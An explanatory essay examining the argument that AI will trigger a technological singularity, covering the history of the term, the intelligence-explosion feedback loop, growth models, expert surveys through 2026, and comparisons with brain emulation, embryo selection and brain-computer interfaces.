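# Why AI is widely expected to trigger the technological singularity: human self-understanding and faster technology

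## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) report in *Singularity Hypotheses* that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters think such a period may come before the middle of the twenty-first century, through progress in artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

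Of these technologies, writers most often name AI as the trigger, and they give two reasons. Machines that think would change how humans understand themselves, and they would speed up the development of technology, because inventing things is a kind of thinking.

### The argument in seven steps

The part about self-understanding has three steps:

1. Machines come to have what humans took to be their own distinction, such as reasoning, language or invention. Assumption: people really do rest their special standing on such an ability, and they accept that the machines have it and do not merely imitate it.
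2. Humans revise their view of themselves. Assumption: people give up the old claim instead of moving it to something that machines still lack, such as feelings or a body.
3. Civilisation changes as a result. Assumption: what people believe about themselves has enough of a hold on law, work, religion and politics that a change in the belief remakes the institutions.

The part about technology has four:

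4. AI systems do research, including research on AI. Assumption: machines can take over so much of the work that the human remainder no longer sets the pace.
5. AI research speeds up. Better AI does more AI research, which produces better AI, and this is the feedback loop at the centre of the whole case. Assumption: each improvement helps enough with the next one to make up for discoveries getting harder, and computing power does not run short.
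6. Technology in general speeds up. Assumption: what other fields lack is mainly ideas and skilled minds, and only to a lesser degree experiments, materials and time.
7. Faster technology transforms civilisation within years or decades. Assumption: firms, governments and households take up new inventions nearly as fast as they appear.

A chain like this is weaker than its links. If each of the four steps about technology had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the step before it held, the chance of reaching the end would be about 41 per cent. (The 80 per cent is only an illustration.)

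The part about self-understanding also has a gap at the end. It concludes that civilisation changes, but nothing in steps 1 to 3 makes technology advance any faster. A slow, expensive machine that convinced everyone it had a mind might unsettle people deeply without changing the pace of invention, and a laboratory full of software that nobody regards as a mind could still double the output of chemistry. So if the Singularity is by definition a period of very fast technological change, the case for that speed has to come from the part about technology. A changed self-image could at most add to the break with the past, or help speed up technology by some route that the three steps leave out.

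### Three meanings of "self-understanding"

The phrase "human self-understanding" has more than one meaning. In steps 1 to 3 it means humanity's self-image: what humans take themselves to be and what they think makes them special. Historians of ideas and philosophers have written the most about this self-image. They usually write about decentering, in which a discovery removes humans from a central or superior place they had claimed. Luciano Floridi's account of computing as a "fourth revolution" after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud belongs to this tradition.

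Self-understanding can also mean the science of mind, or knowledge of how human minds and brains work. A machine that wrote excellent poetry might hurt human pride without teaching psychologists anything about how poets write. In the abstract of his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells work together as a start. On that view, the science of mind helps produce AI, whereas people who expect AI to explain the mind think the machine will come first.

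A third meaning concerns only machines and belongs to the feedback loop in step 5. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating an intelligent machine, teaching it "its own construction" and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine.

The writing on self-image and the writing on faster technology developed separately, the first among philosophers and historians, the second among statisticians, computer scientists and science-fiction authors. The joint argument has no recognised founding text, but the roboticist Murray Shanahan comes fairly close to joining the two parts in *The Technological Singularity* (2015). He wrote that a sudden rise in AI capability would throw into question what it means to be human, and would do so "through force of circumstances, real and present". In that sentence, however, the changed self-understanding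 is an effect of the upheaval, not a cause. A reader who follows Shanahan would take steps 1 to 3 as a description of what the Singularity does to people and look for the trigger in steps 4 to 7.

### How the word acquired its meanings

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam mentioned a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

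Later writers treat this sentence as von Neumann's forecast, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls it his canonical definition. Ulam's text supports less than that. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, and it reports what the conversation "centered on" without saying which speaker had the thought. Ulam does put the sentence before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but that one is about von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science.

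The idea predates the 1950s. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a general "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the curve of progress would resemble a straight line to infinity.

Good introduced machines to the argument in a 1962 essay, starting with one that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. Once that machine had learned how it worked and begun to design its successor, there would be an "explosive development in science", meaning development far faster than had ever occurred in any science. Medicine would make giant strides every month. He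 guessed that this would happen in 1978, and thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling below the level of gifted humans. The volume's editor was less sure, and added a note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. This is a doubt about step 6, the spread of the speed-up from AI to other fields.

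Three years later Good gave the idea its standard form, in a passage that both Vinge and the philosopher David Thorstad quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The claim that it could design better machines is close to true by definition. The passage leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and whether each new generation improves on the last by as much as the one before. Good also said that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", a remark included in a collection of his quotations at organism.earth.

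Vinge applied the older word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. His bibliography lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his first publication on the subject. In that piece, quoted in the science-fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, he wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole.

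Vinge explained the reasoning in a 1993 essay. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because selection has to test everything in the world. Humans can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and they would also build still more intelligent machines in less time. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted AI as one of four routes to it.

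Vinge also noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technology that it never properly absorbed. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he explained the word by saying that things are unknowable beyond that point. This gives "singularity" a second meaning, a limit on prediction. Speed and unpredictability often go together, but change can also be fast and predictable, or slow and unpredictable.

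The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word differently. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, complained that earlier generations had expected the future to be much like their present, and he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Fisher and Severini explain that, in his view, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Before progress stalls, a new technology takes over and improves more steeply than the last, and the successive S-curves add up to steady exponential growth. Growth is exponential because technology builds on itself. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and assembled by hand, and now design using computers that work out many of the details. He extends the same curve back to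 the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

Calling AI a trigger is odd in Kurzweil's version, because the curve of technological progress was rising long before there were computers, and AI is a late stage of it. In Good's version, the ultraintelligent machine starts something that would not otherwise have happened. People who say that AI will trigger the Singularity therefore have Good's or Vinge's version in mind, even when they use Kurzweil's chart.

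### Schools and components

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sorted out the resulting confusion in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by distinguishing three schools of thought on the singularity. He also separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

The core claim of Accelerating Change, Kurzweil's school, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon, Vinge's school, is that minds smarter than human ones would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after them is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can work out what a smarter mind would do without being as smart. The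 core claim of the Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky, is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

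Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both the strong Event Horizon, which holds that nobody can make such forecasts, and the strong Intelligence Explosion, which holds that progress would by then have far outpaced Moore's law. An advocate who combines Kurzweil's dates, Vinge's unpredictability and Good's speed is relying on claims that cannot all be true. Steps 4 to 7 draw mostly on the Intelligence Explosion. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the related community LessWrong also mostly uses "singularity" in this sense.

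Some authors, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. It is clearer to use the first term for the mechanism and the second for the outcome. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence, caused by machines improving machines. The Singularity is what would happen to technology and history if that growth spread. Steps 6 and 7 of the argument connect the two.

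The 2012 overview by Eden and colleagues gives a more formal test. As Thorstad restates it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), any singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Authors have chosen very different quantities. Eden's 2016 report lists intelligence (Good), computations per second for a fixed sum of money (Kurzweil), the growth rate of the economy, and the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. The report also makes superintelligence a separate component, which the earlier definition had only implied.

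Someone can accept some of these components and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones on a cosmic scale. Separating the components also makes a weakness in the argument from self-image easier to see, since that argument concerns discontinuity and involves no growing quantity.

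### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Accelerating" also has two meanings. Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by a constant percentage per year. The rule is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *I* is the quantity, *t* is time and *k* is a constant, and the doubling time is about 0.69/*k* whatever the value of *I*. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with the quantity. The simplest case is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², which gives *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *t*/*T*), where *I*₀ is the starting value and *T* = 1/(*kI*₀). Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times are *T*/2, *T*/4, *T*/8 and so on, which add up to *T*, so the formula reaches infinity at time *T*.

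The table follows two quantities that both take 12 months to double for the first time.

| Doubling | Size afterwards | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: time elapsed | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |
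| 3rd | 8 times | 12 months | 36 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 12 months | 48 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 12 months | 60 months | 0.75 months | 23.25 months |
| 10th | 1,024 times | 12 months | 120 months | about 17 hours | 23.98 months |

The two quantities are indistinguishable after one year, but after two years one has quadrupled and the formula for the other no longer gives a value.

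Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, uses the distinction to show how much its advocates are claiming. Exponential growth accelerates only in the sense that the amount added each year increases; the percentage rate is constant. Such growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Most authors therefore mean something faster. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Kurzweil's position is in between, since he holds that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Doubling times then shrink, as they do in the hyperbolic case, but the quantity never reaches infinity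 at a finite date.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the rule must stop applying by the date *T*, and it may stop much sooner. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growth that economic models describe as exponential or even hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbolic model in which the population became infinite by 2026. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Steep growth up to the present is therefore poor evidence about what happens next, and anyone who defends step 5 needs a reason to think the feedback loop would stay as strong while machine intelligence grows by several factors of ten.

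## How many experts expect it

Surveys offer a partial check on whether AI is "widely expected" to trigger the Singularity. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and one question asks them directly about the argument for an intelligence explosion.

### What AI researchers answered

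*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of that question. Respondents read an argument, attributed to "some people", that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". According to the argument, this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude ..." (more than ten times as fast) in less than five years. Respondents then rated how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct" on a five-band scale.

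Other questions were about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone has put them to work. Each question went to a random part of the sample, so the 2023 figures below are each based on 281 to 299 of the 2,778 people in the sample.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
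|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% ("about even") | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

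The first row is weaker support for the Singularity than it looks, because the argument is worded with "could". Someone can call it broadly correct if they think a tenfold speed-up is possible once machines do nearly all research, even if they don't expect one. When researchers gave a probability for explosive progress within two years of HLMI, the median was only 20 per cent. The 80 per cent in the third row is for a period of thirty years, which is long enough for a fairly gradual acceleration.

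All these forecasts also assume that HLMI arrives. The 2023 respondents as a group gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047. Multiplying that by their probability of explosive progress within two years of HLMI gives about 10 per cent for both happening. This is a rough estimate because it combines answers from different people. Grace and her co-authors similarly concluded that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used the phrase "possible but improbable" in their paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

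The answers behind the median of "about even" also varied widely. In 2016, 12 per cent of respondents found the argument "quite likely" to be correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". Half therefore thought it more likely wrong than right, and the median would have been "unlikely" if a handful of the 232 respondents had answered one band lower. The forecasts were just as scattered, with the middle half of the answers for explosive progress within two years of HLMI running from 5 to 50 per cent.

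Only one in five researchers picked the middle band, so they did not agree that the odds were about even. Many researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but these answers do not show that most expect one.

The expected date of HLMI has moved a good deal. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of its survey. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. AI Impacts kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio dates the publication to September 2026, when the answers were nearly two years old.

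| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected HLMI moved fourteen years earlier. Their median estimates of what would happen in the two years after HLMI did not change, so they had not become more confident that an explosion would follow.

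### What the numbers can bear

The dates in the last two columns of that table are 56 years apart in the latest round and were 69 years apart in the one before. They should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really imagine an AI that does everything better than people but goes unused for generations.

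Grace and her co-authors do not know the cause, but they suggest that it may lie partly in the order of the questions. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to consider four particular jobs and name another that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular cases may have led them to give later dates.

One of the four jobs was AI researcher, and the inconsistency there is directly relevant to the Singularity. In 2016 the group as a whole expected HLMI in 45 years. But the median estimate for automating AI research was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. HLMI includes AI research by definition, so these answers contradict each other. If respondents believed the longer figures, they thought a full feedback loop was about a century away.

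Small changes in wording also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked half the sample for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. These questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 answers to the first implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34 years. AI Impacts averages the two. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the analysts must also fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The dates therefore deserve little trust. The change between rounds is better evidence, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the rounds as very similar in method.

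The response rate was 21 per cent in 2016, 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, and people with strong views about AI may be more likely to reply. The organisers tried to limit this bias by keeping their invitations vague and, in 2023, by offering 50 dollars. In 2016 they also compared respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied, and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This comparison cannot show whether the two groups held different opinions.

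According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Their staff see new systems before anyone else does, but they also have careers and money at stake, so it is hard to say which way their absence skews the result. Economists and specialists in other sciences are also missing. Their absence matters for step 6 of the argument, the spread of the speed-up to technology in general, because expertise in machine learning is of limited help in judging how fast a drug trial or a chip factory can go.

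### Other surveys and panels

An earlier survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, used a less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues note that such a definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal, so the two sets of dates do not form one trend. They also cite a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked a broader group a question almost identical to theirs. The median date for HLMI was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, close to the answer from machine-learning researchers, so the choice of conferences seems to have made little difference to the dates.

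The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fills some of the gaps in these samples. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel includes economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and forecasters with strong records as well as AI scientists. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

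The institute first reported that its panel gave a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, so someone who is sure that progress will be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

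A small poll from October 2026 dealt more directly with the feedback loop. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps create a better version of itself, which can then carry on with little human intervention. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, 26.2 per cent of them thought that this already existed, 21.4 per cent expected it within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9 per cent said it would never happen.

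Nearly half of this group thought the loop had started or soon would. But a system can "help" without making research much faster, so we can infer little from the answers about a tenfold acceleration. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the 26.2 per cent would have a margin of error of more than eight points. And 5.9 per cent of respondents said that superintelligence already exists, which suggests that some interpreted these terms loosely.

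### What prominent people say in 2026

The most prominent joint statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say this might soon trigger an intelligence explosion, meaning that years of AI progress would take months or less.

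They judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also allow that even AI systems with generally superhuman abilities may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. So they defend steps 4 and 5 as a serious possibility and leave step 6 open. They are also not a representative sample of experts, since they chose to sign and several work for companies that build AI.

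Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is done mainly on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own procedures better than anyone else's. In contrast, the 2016 respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the automation of AI researchers decades after HLMI. This disagreement matters more than the dates of HLMI, because a feedback loop requires machines that can do AI research but doesn't require them to do every other job. If Chan and colleagues are right, an intelligence explosion could begin long before the surveys' HLMI dates.

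Some forecasters go further. The AI Futures Project subtitled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). By contrast, an economic model in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) produced an explosion in 49 per cent of its runs.

It is harder to tell what the heads of the AI companies expect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on 12 September for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This shows concern about the pace of AI, but it is not a forecast of the Singularity. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes Altman's expectation as a more qualified version of Vinge's,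 in which AI will speed up science and help create better AI, which will speed up progress further.

On the other side, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for years that today's kind of language model will not lead to human-level intelligence by itself. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent of respondents thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. A person can accept this objection, which applies to step 4, and still believe that machines able to do research would set off an intelligence explosion once somebody builds them.

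### Questions about self-image

These surveys and statements concern the part of the argument about technology. The closest question to one about self-understanding came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel in April and May 2026 how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively. People's abilities and their belief that humans are special could change independently, so the answers don't show how many experts expect AI to change humanity's self-image, or how many think such a change would remake civilisation.

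## Why AI rather than another technology

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can be made about people as well as machines. A commenter on *SRG 4*, a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), rewrote it that way: improving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and an explosion would follow. This version is about as good as the original, so anyone who names AI as the trigger needs a further reason to prefer it to other ways of exceeding human intelligence.

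In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, so Vinge's main evidence, the steady improvement of computers, supports all three and not only AI. He thought "intelligence amplification", the use of computers and networks to extend human minds, would probably be much easier than AI, because engineers could build on a mind that already works instead of first finding out what a mind is.

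Bostrom's list is similar but adds brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer. According to *SRG 4*, he thinks having multiple routes makes it more likely that one will succeed, and that most of them probably lead to machine superintelligence anyway.

### Five properties compared

A technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires the minds produced by one round of improvement to start work on the next soon, so the length of each round and the number of minds that can take part both matter. The table gives a rough comparison. Its entries for emulation assume that the first emulation already exists.

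| Route | Time per generation | Copying | Speed of thought | Inspecting and editing | Dependence on slow biology or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months | Fast and exact, given hardware | Can exceed human speed | Easy to change and test, hard to understand | Low |
| Brain emulation | Possibly months | Fast and exact, given hardware | Can exceed human speed | Easy to change and test, hard to understand | High before the first emulation, low afterwards |
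| Networks and organisations | Years | Slow, because new members need training | Human, for the human members | Partial | High |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Years | One operation per person | Human, for the biological part | Difficult | High |
| Biological enhancement | 20 years or more | One child at a time | Human | Difficult | High |

Digital minds are easier to edit than biological brains. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, gives the example of a researcher who adds neurons to one area of an emulated cortex to see what happens, which would be far more difficult in a living brain. AI developers can likewise change any number in a neural network and run the network again within minutes, although they usually cannot explain what that number does.

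AI and emulation have the same or nearly the same entries in every column but the last. The five properties are therefore a reason to expect the trigger to be software, but they do little to distinguish AI from emulation. Those who favor AI over emulation do so mostly because they expect AI to arrive first.

### Embryo selection, the slow case

Embryo selection shows how much the first column matters. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can read each embryo's genome, add up the small effects of many genetic variants into a "polygenic score", and implant the one with the highest score for intelligence.

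*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports their estimate for the best of ten embryos as an average gain of 11.5 IQ points over an embryo picked at random. They assumed that the predicted IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. With a hundred embryos, the multiple rises only to 2.51 and the gain to 18.8 points.

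The figure of 11.5 assumes the clinic can tell which embryo is best, and later estimates that allow for weak genetic prediction are much lower. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), a simulation study by Shai Carmi and colleagues, put the average gain with the technology of the time at about 2.5 points. The Genetic Literacy Project gives their figure for ten embryos as about three. A later essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives six points as an upper bound for ten embryos with this kind of polygenic score.

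Even at the highest of these estimates, the feedback loop would be slow, because a child needs 20 years or more to become a researcher who can work on the next round. If every generation gained 11.5 points and the gains added up, three generations would add about 35 points in 60 years. At 2.5 points per generation, they would add less than eight.

Shulman and Bostrom also describe a faster version, iterated embryo selection. Laboratories would turn stem cells from the best embryos into sperm and eggs in six months or less, combine these into new embryos, select again, and repeat. Ten rounds might take five years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. Iterated embryo selection is the strongest biological alternative to AI because it could produce very large changes before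 anyone is born. But the children of the last round would still have to grow up before they could improve the method.

Law and medical caution slow this route further. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* noted that British law allowed embryo screening only for serious diseases when Carmi's study appeared. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as experimental, with most of the data coming from models. Companies sell it anyway, and in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) urges governments and professional bodies to consider banning it.

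### How far emulation and interfaces have come

Brain emulation would have all the advantages of software, but researchers have to do a great deal of biology first. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

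To emulate a brain, researchers would record its activity while it is alive, slice it after death to map its wiring, and fit a computer model to both sets of data. Mapping is the most advanced of these steps. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models of the whole fly brain correctly predict some neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. The largest densely mapped pieces of mouse and human brain are each about one cubic millimetre, which is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human brain. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece.

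The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, so a complete map would cost nearly $10 trillion at the zebrafish price. The real price today would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

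Recording neural activity is a harder problem than cost. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The record is about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae, at a speed too low to catch every signal, and about a million neurons, or 1 per cent, in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, which they cannot yet do. They also do not yet know which biological details an emulation needs.

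Brain-computer interfaces face some of the same limits. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million. But the optic nerve connection would require detailed knowledge of the visual system's structure and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the densest probes could record from several thousand neurons at once. In humans, researchers record single neurons only in clinical settings and in very small parts of the brain.

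Bostrom doubts that better electrodes would change much. According to *SRG 4*, he argues that implants carry serious health risks and must compete with eyes, ears and hands, which already move information in and out of the brain very well. The brain's own processing is probably the tighter limit. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. These objections count against the idea that an implant would give its user superhuman intelligence, but they leave plenty of room for medical implants.

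### Copying and speed

The clearest advantage of software is that a trained AI can be copied. Training a human researcher takes decades, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A company that trains one AI researcher can run thousands of copies the same day if it has enough hardware.

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over 100 days. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. After training, the company can use the same hardware to run the model. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hardware can run about 58,000 copies at once.

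The figure of 10¹⁵ is only an illustration. It is the lower end of the range that *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives for the human brain, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. An AI researcher might need far more or far less than a brain does, which would change the number of copies in inverse proportion. The last column of the table also accounts for working hours, since software can work all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40.

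| Operations per second per copy | Copies on the same hardware | Equivalent number of people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | about 580,000 | about 2.4 million |
| 10¹⁵ | about 58,000 | about 240,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | about 5,800 | about 24,000 |

Even the last row represents a very large workforce. By comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The real number of copies could be lower than the table shows, because copies need more than processing power. In simulations of mammalian brains, for example, memory and the connections between chips reach their limits before processing power does.

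The larger uncertainty is how much the copies would contribute. In the table, each copy counts as one more person, but 58,000 identical researchers might all have the same idea and overlook the same mistake. Even 58,000 different researchers would not make 58,000 times the progress of one, because each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

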